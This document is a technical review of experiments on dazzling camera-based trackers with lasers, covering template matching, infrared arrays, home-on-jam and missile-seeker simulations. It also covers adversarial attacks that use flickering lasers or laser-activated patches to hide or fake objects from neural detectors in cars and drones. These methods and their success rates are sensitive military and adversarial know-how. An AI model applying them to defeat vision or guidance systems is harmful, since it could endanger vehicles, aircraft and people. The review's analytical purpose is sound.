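In *Assessment of laser-dazzling effects on TV cameras by means of pattern recognition* (2007), Durécu, Vasseur and colleagues dazzled a black-and-white television camera with a pulsed green laser while it viewed a set of simple shapes. Ritt and Eberle, who adapted their triangle test from this work, describe the shapes as the letters N, H, E, U and V. A program extracted the edges from each frame and searched for areas that correlated well with a reference symbol. The team varied the laser's repetition rate, its pulse energy and the position of the shapes relative to the laser spot.

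Dazzle stopped the program from recognising clear symbols. It also caused many false alarms, because the glare produced spurious edges that resembled the reference symbol. When a weapon's tracker finds no match, it can coast on its prediction and search again, but if it accepts a false match, it steers the weapon towards it.

*Dazzling Evaluation of the Impact of a High-Repetition-Rate CO2 Pulsed Laser* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test in the long-wave infrared (LWIR). The team fired short laser pulses with a wavelength of 10.6 micrometres at an uncooled 400 by 300 pixel LWIR camera 50.8 metres away.

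The program searched the images in two stages. In the first, it used a version of the Canny edge detector, a standard algorithm that smooths the image, measures how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel and thins the steepest places to lines. The program discarded short or faint lines as noise. It then used the curvature of each remaining line to sort strong edges from weak ones, and kept a weak edge only if it touched a strong one. In the second stage, it slid a template of the target's edges over the result and took the position with the highest normalised correlation as the match.

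Matching failed at powers of 0.4 milliwatts and above when the target was 1.1 metres from the centre of the laser spot, and at 1.5 milliwatts and above when it was 1.7 metres away. As in the earlier experiment, the laser created many false edges.

The 1.1 and 1.7 metres are offsets between the target and the laser spot, although Zheng and colleagues discuss them as if they were ranges and explain the higher power by the scattering and weakening of the beam on its way to a more distant target. The laser was 50.8 metres from the camera in both cases, so the experiment gives no information about how the required power changes with range. It does show that a target close to the glare disappears before one farther from it, as the equations for diffraction and scatter predict.

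The power steps were too coarse to test those equations any further. The reported thresholds correspond to the steps at 0.37 milliwatts for matching at 1.1 metres and 1.59 milliwatts for matching at 1.7 metres. The true thresholds could lie anywhere between these and the next lower steps, 0.14 and 0.37 milliwatts, so their ratio could be anything from 1 to about 11. If a target disappears once the laser light at its position reaches a fixed level, diffraction alone gives a ratio of 3.7, and scatter with Ritt's measured slope of −1.86 gives about 2.2. Both ratios fall within that range.

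### Infrared detectors under strong light

Infrared arrays do not always saturate as simply as the optical models assume, especially under short pulses.

Hueber, Vincent and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis and quantification of laser-dazzling effects on IR focal plane arrays*, exposed an array of indium antimonide, a common MWIR detector material, to picosecond laser pulses. As the irradiance increased, the response of a single detector element was linear at first and then logarithmic. With further increases the element's output began to fall, and eventually it had a permanent offset.

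The third stage could make the centre of a laser spot look darker than its rim. Software that counts pixels at their maximum value would then underestimate the dazzled area. A centroid tracker might be less affected, because the brightness-weighted centre of a symmetrical ring is still at the laser's position. In a second paper from 2007, Schleijpen and colleagues also found a strongly non-linear response to short, high-energy pulses and discussed what it might mean for countermeasures that use them.

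In *Laser in-band IR countermeasures and assessment of dazzling effects*, Muller, Bruder and Merlat (2024) exposed a thermal imager to in-band laser pulses. They first varied the exposure at a fixed integration time, the period over which a pixel collects light for one frame, and then varied the integration time at a fixed power. Dazzle eased as the power and the integration time increased. They concluded that the imager had entered a non-linear regime and switched to a state of "self-protection". The contours and contrast of the scene also had a major influence. However, they had removed the imager's own lens, whose scatter would normally determine much of the size of the dazzle spot, so a complete camera may behave differently.

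An earlier experiment found the opposite effect of integration time. *Mitigation of laser dazzle effects on a mid-wave infrared thermal imager* (2019) describes an indium antimonide array illuminated by a 4.58-micrometre laser at up to about 13 milliwatts. The imager cycled through four integration times from frame to frame, so they could be compared under nearly the same conditions. Shorter integration times shrank the dazzle pattern but probably also reduced background contrast.

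Differences between the lasers may explain part of the disagreement. A shorter integration time dims a continuous laser and the scene equally, but a nanosecond pulse still delivers all its energy, so only the scene becomes darker. This would favour long integration times under pulsed light, but it would not explain why dazzle eased at higher power.

*Microcontroller-based pulse coding of quantum cascade lasers for infrared countermeasures and communication* (2025) reports tests of a modulated laser on a cooled indium antimonide array. At long integration times, the main effect was saturation of the illuminated spot. At short integration times, horizontal bands appeared across the whole frame, which the paper attributes to the read-out circuit. A shorter integration time may therefore shrink the dazzle spot but degrade the rest of the image. The bands would add long straight edges far from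 the laser, where optical models of the spot predict a clean image. In *non linear laser dazzling an off band filtered mid infrared image* (2024), dazzle was visible even through filters that should exclude the laser's wavelength.

Bench results apply only to a limited extent beyond the camera and laser that produced them. Zheng and colleagues expect their evaluation method to work for continuous lasers too, because continuous light also saturates pixels. But their uncooled camera measures how much the radiation warms each pixel, whereas an indium antimonide array collects the charge that the radiation releases. These two types of infrared camera can therefore respond differently to the same pulse before any tracking software receives the image.

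### Home-on-jam

When the laser is on the target, even a badly dazzled image contains useful information for the missile. *IR imaging seekers may be very resistant to laser jamming* (Caplan, 2014), a modelling study by a countermeasures consultant, gives two reasons. The glare does not fill the field of view, so parts of the aircraft may remain visible at the edge of the glare. Brightness also falls steeply from the centre of the glare, so the missile can locate the laser with a simple gradient calculation. The aircraft cannot leave the field of view, as it might after releasing a flare, because it has to keep its beam on the seeker.

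The gradient is available only where the camera has not clipped the signal, but a centroid tracker can also home on a clipped disc. A better objection is that real glare may be lopsided or streaked, which would shift the centre. The size of the shift depends on the seeker's optics, and Caplan's model does not determine it.

Caplan adds that a defender can hardly know which algorithms a missile uses, because its makers can change the software after the missile enters service. This weakens any countermeasure designed to defeat one tracker, and success against one template-matching program on a bench is weak evidence of success against others.

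Belgium's Royal Military Academy has studied ways around home-on-jam in its project *Laser countermeasures to combat ‘smart’ infrared imaging guided threats*, which was due to run from June 2022 to June 2026. The project aimed to identify the properties a laser beam needs to counter imaging seekers, especially those that track with artificial intelligence.

In a 2022 experiment, Lewis and colleagues dazzled an MWIR imager with a 4.6-micrometre laser, repeatedly interrupting the beam. They concluded that intermittent dazzle could make a DIRCM system more effective. An interrupted beam may also leave the tracker some clear frames, so the benefit probably depends on how the tracker handles sudden changes. Intermittent dazzle might disrupt a tracker that updates its template on every frame more than one that stops updating when the image changes abruptly.

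In 2023, Lewis and colleagues tried to deceive the seeker with false targets instead of hiding the aircraft completely. They varied the beam in space and time, and projected silhouettes of aerial targets onto an MWIR imager at the position of the laser spot. They measured the effect with template matching that tolerates changes in target size, and described the results as promising.

The experiment suggests that a changing pattern can disturb template matching, but it does not show that a missile would miss. To cause a miss, the false targets would have to draw the aim point far enough from the laser and keep it there while the missile steers and the aircraft grows in the image. The study calls its matching algorithm AI, but it compares an image with stored templates, which is a classical method, so the result applies more to correlation trackers than to neural detectors.

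### Image measures and task failure

The simplest measure of dazzle is the number of saturated pixels. Schleijpen and colleagues converted this number, N, into the diameter of a disc with the same area, 2√(N/π) pixels. The method works with any scene and needs no target, but it does not show whether a tracker can still follow one.

Ritt and Eberle compared this measure with the triangle test on a camera whose protection they had switched off. They counted a circle of triangles as obscured when the program identified fewer than 75% of them correctly. At three of the four laser wavelengths, the radius of the obscured area did not match the radius of the saturated disc. When they lowered the requirement to 50%, the two radii agreed well at those wavelengths. For this camera and these high-contrast shapes, the edge of the saturated area was a fair guide to where template matching worked about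 half the time. But the program began to fail outside that area, presumably because of the haze.

The measurements by Zheng and colleagues do not show such a link. The table gives the four power steps around their two thresholds.

| Power (milliwatts) | Dazzled pixels, target at 1.1 m | Matching at 1.1 m | Dazzled pixels, target at 1.7 m | Matching at 1.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 62,527 | Works | 64,691 | Works |
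| 0.37 | 73,856 | Fails | 74,119 | Works |
| 1.59 | 74,798 | Fails | 75,586 | Fails |
| 6.82 | 95,052 | Fails | 95,986 | Fails |

For the target at 1.7 metres, raising the laser power from 0.37 to 1.59 milliwatts increased the number of dazzled pixels by only 2%, but matching went from success to failure. At 0.37 milliwatts, the program lost one target and found the other, even though the number of dazzled pixels in the whole frame was almost the same for the two offsets.

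The counts of dazzled pixels are also questionable. At the highest power they reach 123,792 and 127,443, but the camera has only 120,000 pixels. A disc of 74,119 pixels would have a radius of 154 pixels. If the target stood beside the laser, and the lens had the 50-millimetre focal length that the team gives for a separate damage test, the target at 1.7 metres was only about 98 pixels from the centre of the spot. The disc would then have covered the target at a power at which matching still worked, so many of the pixels counted as dazzled must have kept some information about the scene.

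The triangle test is closer to a real task because the program has to find a shape and determine its direction. But Ritt and Eberle lowered the correlation threshold from 0.8 for clean images to 0.5 for dazzled ones, then removed the resulting false detections using a map of the true triangles, which a seeker would not have. The test therefore counts missed and misread targets but not the false alarms that Durécu and colleagues found to be very common.

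A third measure, the structural similarity index, compares the dazzled image with a clean one through a small window that slides over both. In each position it computes

SSIM = (2μ_x·μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)]

Here μ_x and μ_y are the average brightness of the two windows, σ_x² and σ_y² are their variances, and σ_xy is their covariance. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. The index for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

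On the triangle board, the index fell as laser power increased, then rose slightly when nearly the whole image was saturated. Ritt and Eberle attribute the rise to the resemblance between an entirely white image and the board, which is mostly blank.

The average score can stay high even when the laser hides every target. Suppose the clean board has a brightness of 200 on a scale that ends at 255, and the laser saturates every pixel, so all the dark triangles disappear. Ignoring noise, a window on the blank board scores 0.97, while a window across the edge of a triangle scores less than 0.01. If 95% of the windows are blank, the average is about 0.92. A small target against a clear sky poses the same problem. The index works better in scenes with more detail, and Ritt and Eberle recommend it for those.

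Correlation with a template should be the best predictor of whether dazzling defeats a correlation tracker, because the tracker uses the same quantity to find its target. Zheng and colleagues set the limit for successful dazzling at a correlation of 0.467 for the target at 1.1 metres and 0.542 for the target at 1.7 metres. A score of 0.50 would mean that the tracker still works at 1.1 metres but has failed at 1.7 metres. For the damage test, in which the laser permanently blacked out a quarter of the image, they chose limits of 0.449 and 0.481.

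The team set these limits partly by eye, after looking at the matching results. The limits therefore describe the images they came from and do not predict failure in new ones. To test whether such limits can predict failure, a laboratory would have to set them using one group of images and apply them to another.

A fixed limit may not work anyway, because the target only has to score higher than every false match. A score of 0.45 at the target is enough if the best false match reaches only 0.40, but 0.60 is too low if a false edge reaches 0.65. The gap between the true match and the best false match is more informative than either score alone. It is also easy to calculate on a bench, where the experimenter knows the target's position.

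None of the four measures reliably predicts task failure across these experiments. Hueber and colleagues noted in 2010 that dazzle studies used such varied criteria that their results could not be compared, and later work still uses different criteria. Laboratories could make their results comparable by reporting, for each frame, whether the algorithm found the target, found nothing or chose something else, and could then use the image measures to help explain failures.

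This direct count matters even more for a neural detector, which has no template score to examine. In *Method of quality assessment based on convolution feature similarity*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2020) proposed an indirect measure that compares the features a convolutional network computes from an image before and after laser disturbance. They tested the measure in simulation. However, the features can change without causing the detector to miss the target.

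## Experiments with neural networks under laser light and lost pixels

Most experiments that test neural networks on images from a dazzled camera come from computer security. The researchers are concerned with driverless cars and surveillance cameras rather than missiles, so they use visible light and everyday objects. They measure the network's errors directly, and the failure rates often exceed 80%. These rates combine errors caused by lost image information with errors caused by false structure in the image.

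A saturated pixel holds no information about the scene, and no training can recover what it failed to record. Below saturation, the scene is still in the image, but the laser adds a pattern to it. A network may mistake the rim of a spot or the edge of a stripe for part of an object, though training on dazzled images could teach it to ignore such patterns.

### Lost pixels without a laser

The best evidence on lost pixels comes from a study that used no laser, *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, by van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organisation TNO. They tested CLIP networks on vehicle photographs, covering growing parts of the images with grey. CLIP networks learn to match images with written descriptions, so they can name a vehicle without special training on it. The photographs came from public sources and showed 18 types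 of vehicle, including the T-72 and Leopard 2 tanks and a military truck, with about 30 test images per type.

The team covered from 0 to 100% of each image in steps of 5%. Three patterns were coarse (a block advancing from the left edge, six vertical bars, and randomly chosen squares of a grid) and two were fine (rain streaks, and snow dots one to three pixels wide). For each pattern, the team averaged the accuracy over all levels of cover and divided it by the accuracy on the uncovered images, so a network unaffected by the cover would score 100%.

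One mid-sized network recognised 81.0% of the uncovered vehicles. On average it kept 78.9% of that accuracy under the coarse patterns, but only 61.3% under the fine ones. With about 80% of the image covered, its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points under the bars, to about 59%, and by 60.2 points under the rain, to about 21%, compared with about 6% for guessing.

The number of lost pixels therefore does not predict failure well. Bars leave strips wide enough to show a turret or a row of wheels, while rain breaks up every part of the vehicle. Maps of the image regions that influenced one network's answer fit this explanation. When a solid block hid part of the vehicle, the network relied on the part that was still visible. Under rain, the regions it relied on began to spread into the background at only 20% cover.

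The experiment removes the laser but not all the false edges, because the fine patterns also add edges. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a block that covers a fifth of the area has a single inner edge 224 pixels long. Covering the same area with dots three pixels wide takes about 1,400 dots, whose edges total about 13,000 pixels.

A single round dazzle spot resembles the solid block more than the rain, so a network should tolerate it fairly well as long as enough of the target remains visible. Streaks, bands and noise should do more harm than a spot that affects the same number of pixels. In both cases, the harm may be greater than with the grey cover, because saturated pixels are white and usually contrast more strongly with the scene.

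The design of the network made a large difference under snow but little behind the advancing block. Van Woerden and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which builds up its answer from small local filters, with a transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates every patch to all the others. Each recognised 34.8% of the uncovered vehicles. Under snow, the convolutional network kept 38.2% of that accuracy and the transformer 60.0%. Behind the block, they kept 72.2% and 74.8%, respectively. The laser experiments described below all used convolutional networks or detectors built on them, so their results may overstate how often a transformer would fail.

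When the team trained only the last layer of one network on the 18 vehicle types, its accuracy on uncovered images rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, but the share of that accuracy it kept under snow fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. The team calls this a trade-off. However, multiplying the two figures gives an average accuracy under snow of 30.0% before the training and 31.7% after it, so the trained network was slightly more accurate even under snow. A tester who compares only relative losses could therefore reject the more accurate network.

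The percentages refer to the whole image, not to the vehicle. A block that enters from the left may cover only grass at first, which makes the results for coarse patterns look better. The team ran each evaluation only once, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Stripes from a flickering laser

Security researchers often use the rolling shutter, which turns a flickering laser into stripes. In *They See Me Rollin’* (2021), Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues produced stripes on all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, including webcams, surveillance cameras and a smartphone. A camera that exposes all its rows at once showed no stripes.

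Their large test was partly simulated. They recorded the stripes with a surveillance camera in near darkness, then overlaid the recordings on video from BDD100K, a collection of road scenes filmed from cars, and VIRAT, a collection of surveillance footage. They ran two detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, on the resulting frames, which numbered about 7 million. They counted an object as hidden if no box in the altered frame overlapped its original box by more than half.

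The stripes hid up to 90% of the objects from SSD and up to 65% from Faster R-CNN. SSD takes 30 milliseconds per frame, compared with 89 for Faster R-CNN, but is somewhat less accurate. A small drone with a weak processor may have to make the same trade-off. The original boxes came from the detectors, not from human labels, so a false detection that disappeared also counted as a hidden object.

The team varied the number of stripes but kept the total lit area the same, which helps to separate the two effects. Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones, particularly small objects, so the arrangement of the affected pixels must account for the difference. Narrow stripes spread over the frame touch more objects and add more edges to each object they cross. The experiment does not show how much each contributes, but the result agrees with TNO's.

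The overlay omits some effects of a real laser. When extracting the stripes, the team discarded every pixel with a brightness of 10 or less out of 255, which removed faint haze. Stored frames also cannot show how the camera's automatic exposure would respond to the laser. Exposure strongly affected the results of this test, because longer exposures widened the stripes and hid more objects. Cameras choose long exposures in dim light, so the same laser should do more harm at dusk than at noon.

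Köhler and colleagues also compared the stripes with ordinary blinding, but only by how much the image changed from one frame to the next, which indicates how easily an operator could notice the interference. Measures such as structural similarity detected almost every blinded frame, whereas at short exposures the striped frames changed about as much as normal video does. The comparison does not include a count of the objects that a plain dazzle spot would hide from the same detectors, which would be more useful for a seeker.

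### The coffee mug experiment

Random stripes already do considerable harm. In *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Stein, Hazan and Stern (2025) also search for stripes that do more harm. They also wanted to keep people nearby from noticing the light. The eye averages rapid flicker over time, so brief pulses can look faint to a person and still saturate rows of the camera.

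The network was ResNet50, a convolutional classifier that assigns an image to one of 1,000 classes. The team first measured the stripes that a pulsed laser produced in a laptop camera, then built a simulation of them. The simulated and recorded patterns had a structural similarity of 93%. A program then searched for the arrangement of stripes that would raise the classifier's error most for a given amount of light. The laser could not synchronise with the camera, so the stripes would fall in a different place in each frame, and the program averaged the error over the possible positions.

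The simulation measured error by the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. For an image of a coffee mug, the classifier began to fail at a loss of about 2, or a probability of about 14%. It failed at every light level tested when the mug filled 85% of the view, but was much less affected at the lowest levels when the mug filled 40%. The larger mug may have been harder to classify because more of the stripes crossed it. If so, a target would not necessarily become easier to recognise as it grew in the image. The 2023 version of the study, *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks*, extended the simulation to objects that filled between 15% and 90% of the view and found an average failure rate of 90%.

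For the bench test, the team placed a real coffee mug in front of the laptop camera in a dark room, with a small red laser beside it. ResNet50 gave the wrong class in 85% of 254 trials. Longer pulses raised the failure rate to about 98%, but also made the laser visible over a wider range of angles.

If the 254 trials were independent, the sampling error on 85% would be about 4 percentage points either way. But every trial used the same mug and camera, so this figure does not indicate how well the method would work on other objects. Stein, Hazan and Stern chose a dark room because a light is hardest to hide from people in the dark, but the darkness probably also made the laser more effective. Cameras usually lengthen their exposure in dim scenes, and longer exposures made the stripes more harmful in the 2021 study.

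The 85% failure rate suggests that the stripe pattern itself misled the classifier, because lost pixels alone would probably have caused fewer failures. If the exposure was the same as during calibration, the stripes covered about a fifth of the rows. In TNO's test, the convolutional network kept half its accuracy on average behind vertical bars, and that average includes levels of cover up to 100%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different networks, objects and classes. A run with randomly placed stripes of the same total area would have tested the effect of the pattern properly, but Stein, Hazan and Stern report none.

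### A laser that activates a printed patch

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that a program designs to mislead a network. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *L-HAWK*, designed patches that have little effect until a laser adds a coloured stripe to the camera's image. This experiment differs most from simple dazzle because the patch contributes most of the deceptive structure and the laser activates it.

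The team tried to make a detector miss a real object, report an object that was not there, or give an object the wrong class and box. In the stationary test, four cameras in a parked car filmed the patches, and the detectors Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 processed the video. The published average success rates are 99.8% for hiding an object, 88.4% for creating one and 90.3% for altering one. These averages include runs without the laser, which counted as successes if the patch had no effect. With the laser on, the rates are 99.6%, 79.0% and 84.4%.

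The team then drove a car towards the patches at 5 kilometres per hour. The table averages the results over the three detectors. The middle column shows how each patch performed against the detector it was designed for, and the last column shows how it performed against the other two.

| Aim | Parked car, laser on | Moving car, intended detector | Moving car, other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 99.6% | 100% | 90.3% |
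| Create an object | 79.0% | 83.3% | 26.7% |
| Alter an object | 84.4% | 68.7% | 38.3% |

The scoring favours the laser because each video had about 300 frames, but the team reported results for the best run of consecutive frames, which was 150 frames for the parked car and 50 for the moving one. If the moving car is also scored over 150 frames, the success rate on the intended detector falls from 83.3% to 44.4% for creating an object and from 68.7% to 34.4% for altering one, while the rate for hiding one stays at 98.0%. For a tracker that can coast through a short gap in detections, the relevant measure is the success rate over the whole approach, not over the worst two seconds.

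The last column is relevant to the difference between hiding a real object and creating a false one. Hiding an object only requires damaging features that most detectors depend on, whereas creating one requires a pattern that resembles what a particular detector has learned. A patch that deceived one detector usually failed on another. Caplan's objection that a defender can hardly know a missile's algorithms therefore applies more strongly to false targets than to concealment. However, the hiding rates combine the effects of the stripe and the patch. Liu and colleagues suggest that the green stripe damaged the features of the stop sign, so the laser might have hidden some signs without any patch.

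In computer tests with realistic scattered light, patches that the team designed without modeling that light succeeded in 41.8% of cases, while those designed with glare from real camera frames succeeded in 94.4%. A simulation that paints clean stripes on stored photographs can therefore give a very misleading failure rate.

The team also tested a small robot that was supposed to stop when it recognised a stop sign. The average success rate was above 80%. Because the detector's errors changed the robot's behaviour, this test is a little closer to the case of a guided weapon than a count of wrong labels is.

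### Light without a designed pattern

Experiments with optimised patterns provide little evidence about the effect of a laser that merely shines into a lens. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studied two sets of fixed laser patterns, bright streaks and green circles, which need no continuous adjustment. Its main purpose was to build a detector for such interference. According to Vanderbilt University's summary of the study, the patterns reduced object recognition and disrupted the combination of camera data with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. This supports the view that a pattern can do harm without being tailored to each frame, but the summary does not quantify the harm.

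*PaniCar* (2025) deals with much weaker light, but the light is on the target itself, as it would be with a DIRCM turret. The team filmed a car with its emergency lights flashing and ran four detectors on every frame. The lens flare changed the tones of the car in the image, and the detectors' confidence rose and fell with the flashing. The losses depended on the flashing pattern and the detector. Under blue lights, Faster R-CNN still found the car in 90% of the frames, even when the team accepted only detections scoring at least 0.9.

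Emergency lights cannot replace a jamming laser in a test, because a laser can saturate far more of the image. But the result shows how much the choice of threshold matters. A low threshold would have kept more of the weak detections but also produced more false ones, so a tester has to report false alarms as well as misses.

### Networks that grade dazzle

Some Chinese researchers use neural networks to measure dazzle. In *Evaluation method of laser jamming effect based on deep learning*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained four sizes of the YOLOv5 detector on 3,020 images of laser interference, taken from different angles and distances. The trained network draws a box around the dazzled area, grades its severity and calculates the share of the image it covers. Its accuracy was above 80%.

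This is not evidence that YOLOv5 resists dazzle, because the network's target is the laser spot. A stronger laser makes the spot easier to find and a tank behind it harder to find, so a detector could grade every image correctly without ever detecting the tank. Fan and colleagues wanted to replace subjective judgement, but a network trained on labelled grades learns to reproduce them. If people assigned those grades by eye, the result still depends on their judgement.

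Gao and colleagues' 2020 measure, based on changes in a convolutional network's features, relates more closely to recognition. Because these features are sensitive to occlusion, the measure can use them to estimate how much of the important content the laser has hidden. Unlike many earlier measures, it does not require the position of the laser spot or the target.

That is convenient for grading, but it removes the information needed to decide whether a seeker would fail. The features can change while the target is still in plain view, and they may change very little overall when a small target disappears. To test whether the measure predicts failure, a laboratory would have to run a detector on the same images and check whether it misses more targets when the features change more.

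### The missing comparison

No public study appears to have run a classical tracker and a neural network on the same laser-dazzled frames. The bench experiments by Zheng and colleagues and by Lewis and colleagues used only template matching, while the security experiments used only neural networks.

The conference volumes most likely to contain such a study do not list one. SPIE's *High-Power Lasers and Technologies for Optical Countermeasures II* (2024) lists a test by Goyvaerts, Földes and colleagues (2024) of dazzle on the cameras and collision avoidance of commercial drones, but no comparison of recognition algorithms. In the next volume, *High-Power Lasers and Technologies for Optical Countermeasures III* (2025), two of the papers on dazzle measure the performance of human shooters. SPIE's *Artificial Intelligence for Security and Defence Applications III* (2025) lists TNO's study of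 hidden pixels and papers on adversarial patches and on camouflage against AI, but no title about laser dazzle. A comparison could still appear in a paper whose title does not mention it, or in the Chinese-language literature.

Gao and colleagues may have come closest to comparing classical and learned recognition. According to the preprint of Zheng and colleagues' infrared bench study (2024), Gao's team calculated how much of the target the laser hid, how well the target still correlated with a template, and how far the network's features changed. The template correlation is a classical measure and the feature change is a learned one, but neither is a count of targets found or lost.

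Comparing failure rates across separate studies cannot fill the gap. Zheng and colleagues report the laser power at which a template match fails in the infrared, while Stein, Hazan and Stern report the share of visible-light frames that a classifier gets wrong. The cameras, targets, lasers and definitions of failure also differ. Spurious edges misled the classical algorithm that Durécu and colleagues tested, so one cannot assume that only neural networks are vulnerable to false structure.

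A laboratory could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by recording a scene with and without the laser and preparing two further versions of each frame. The first would fill the saturated pixels with the average brightness of their surroundings, which removes information while adding little structure. The second would add the laser's pattern to the clean frame, too dimly to saturate any pixel, so that it adds structure and leaves most of the information intact. Running a correlation tracker and a neural detector on all four versions would show which algorithm fails first and which of the two effects is responsible.

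### From road scenes to seekers

The arrangement of the affected pixels matters as much as their number, and this is the result most likely to apply to seekers. It was found in different kinds of network, with grey cover on military vehicles and with laser stripes on road scenes. The large differences between networks should also apply to seekers. A test of one network, especially an older one such as SSD or ResNet50, is a poor guide to how another will perform.

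These patterns may not work against a seeker. The stripes need a rolling shutter, which most cheap drone cameras probably have but a seeker may not. In the *L-HAWK* tests, a green stripe made it easier to hide a stop sign and a red stripe made it easier to create a false one, presumably because stop signs are red. These colour effects need a colour camera, so they would not occur in an infrared image from a single waveband. Such an image also has less detail, and a distant aircraft may span fewer than 9 by 9 pixels, whereas the coffee mug filled a large part of the view.

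Mislabeling a target is also a different failure from missing it. ResNet50 assigns every image to one of 1,000 classes, with no option to report that nothing is there, and it outputs no position that could steer a weapon. A seeker with a detector might label a tank as a truck but still draw the box in the right place, and the weapon would still fly to the tank if its software accepts both classes. A home-on-jam seeker might even be able to aim at the laser spot after the network has lost the target's shape. None of the network experiments measured how far from the target a weapon would have aimed.

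The failure rates also have different implications for video than for still images. Suppose a camera takes 30 frames per second, each frame fails independently with a probability of 85%, and a tracker can coast for half a second without a detection. The probability that all 15 frames in a given half-second fail is 0.85¹⁵, or about 9%. At a failure rate of 98%, it is about 74%. A difference of 13 percentage points in still-image results could therefore determine whether a tracker usually recovers. Real frames are not independent, and if failures come in long runs, the tracker will lose the target more often than this calculation suggests.

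Counting lost frames still misses cases where the tracker follows the wrong object. *Banshee* (2026), which disturbs a drone's stabilised camera with sound instead of light, counts an attack as successful only if the tracker consistently follows a false target. A dazzle test could use the same criterion, but it would need video with at least two plausible targets and a camera that turns in response to the tracker's output.

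## Simulated engagements with flares and infrared decoys

Unlike tests on stored frames, a simulated engagement can include a false target and a seeker that turns in response to its own tracker. Engineers have used such simulations to study flares against classical trackers since at least 2004. Almost all the public evidence on learned recognisers and flares also comes from simulated scenes, but most of it consists of single-frame scores, which do not show whether the missile would have hit.

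### How a synthetic engagement works

A typical program starts with a three-dimensional model of the aircraft. The user gives each surface a temperature and an emissivity (how strongly it radiates compared with an ideal emitter), and the program calculates how much each one radiates in the seeker's waveband. The engine, the exhaust plume and the skin warmed by fast flight need separate values. The flare is another object in the scene, with a brightness that rises and then fades and a path determined by its starting velocity, gravity and air resistance.

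The program then calculates how much of this radiation reaches the seeker. For a source small enough to count as a point, the irradiance at range R is

E = I·τ(R) / R²

where I is the power the source radiates per unit of solid angle towards the seeker and τ(R) is the fraction that the air transmits. Halving the range makes the source at least four times as strong. The aircraft also grows in the image. If each pixel covers half a milliradian, an aircraft 15 metres long seen from the side spans 6 pixels at 5 kilometres and 60 pixels at 500 metres.

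A sensor model turns the radiation into a picture with blur, noise and a saturation level. The tracker computes the target's direction from the picture, and a missile model calculates how far the missile can turn before the next frame. The program then moves every object and redraws the scene. At the end of the run, it reports the miss distance, which is the smallest distance between missile and aircraft.

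Engineers call this a closed loop. In an open-loop test, they run the recogniser on stored frames, so a mistake in one frame does not affect the next.

An error in any component can change the outcome. In the earlier centroid example, halving the modelled flare's brightness would reduce the aiming error from 21.4 to 16.7 pixels. Only measurements can correct such errors. Countermeasure simulations need measurements both to make predictions realistic and to validate those predictions, according to an article in EngineerIT (2011).

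### Why the evidence is synthetic

Armed forces rarely publish footage of aircraft releasing flares, especially footage taken from an approaching missile. A neural network needs thousands of labelled images, and a simulator can label them automatically because it placed every object in the scene. The simulator can also repeat an approach from any direction without an aircraft or a test range.

For their work on an aircraft tracker, Wu and colleagues filmed a real aircraft with an MWIR camera, but the footage contained no decoys, so they had to simulate the scenes with decoys. Most of the trackers they tried followed the real aircraft reliably. In the simulated scenes, most also held the aircraft until it released decoys, then drifted to a decoy. The decoys probably caused the drift in the simulation, but these results cannot show that real decoys would have the same effect.

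Some studies have used real data instead of simulations. An early neural network classified bright objects as aircraft or flares from a few measured properties, and was right more than 98% of the time on real data. A person would probably have misjudged most of the images it got wrong. But other software had already separated the objects from the background, which made the task much easier than finding an aircraft in a full frame.

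### Classical trackers and the validation problem

*Modeling countermeasures to imaging infrared seekers* (Cox, Batten and colleagues, 2004) describes Fly-In, a simulation from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Dstl built it to analyse existing countermeasures and to try out new ones before testing them against surrogate seekers, research devices that stand in for real missiles.

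Fly-In takes its aircraft signatures from a NATO model and its missile motion from another Dstl model, both of which Dstl had validated against trials data. The team also measured flares extensively in several infrared wavebands, and measured how lasers affect the optics and detector of a surrogate seeker. However, imaging seekers were so new that the team had no actual threat missile to study, so they could not check the simulated image processing against the software it was meant to represent.

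Cox and colleagues' main finding was that existing countermeasures could be very effective against imaging seekers because they defeated the image-processing algorithms, but the finding is weakened because they could not validate those algorithms. In a simulation, flares will work well against a simple centroid tracker but may work poorly against a better one. Ten years later, Caplan modelled a tracker that could find the centre of the glare and concluded that imaging seekers may resist lasers, whereas Cox and colleagues had expected lasers to play a growing part in protecting aircraft.

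An open surrogate seeker solves part of the problem. Schleijpen (2007) describes one whose parameters were all available to a NATO research group, which could therefore validate simulations from end to end. Such a test can show that a simulation reproduces a known seeker, but not that the seeker resembles an enemy's.

Ship simulations show that the flare model can matter as much as the tracker. Ramaswamy and Vaitekunas added a tracker to the ship simulator ShipIR/NTCS. The tracker works with several centroid algorithms, including brightness-weighted and binary versions. It groups bright pixels into clusters, chooses a small set of clusters that is still large enough to count as a target, and aims at their weighted centre. They tested it on a generic destroyer with and without flares.

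Flaws in the simulator's original flare model turned out to be preventing reliable tracking. A new model, which represents a flare as a cloud of particles, removed these flaws. When its developers compared the new model with infrared measurements of a real decoy, they had to refine it again, and the changes were so large that they also had to overhaul how the tracker detects flares and finds the ship afterwards. Some of the tracker's early failures were therefore caused by the simulation and should not be counted as successes for the flares.

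Unlike most studies, Wu and colleagues connected a tracker to the simulated missile's controls. They simulated approaches from seven directions, from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 30. To compare trackers, however, they drew all the trackers' boxes on the same frames. Different steering would have produced different frames, so at most one tracker can have steered the missile in each sequence.

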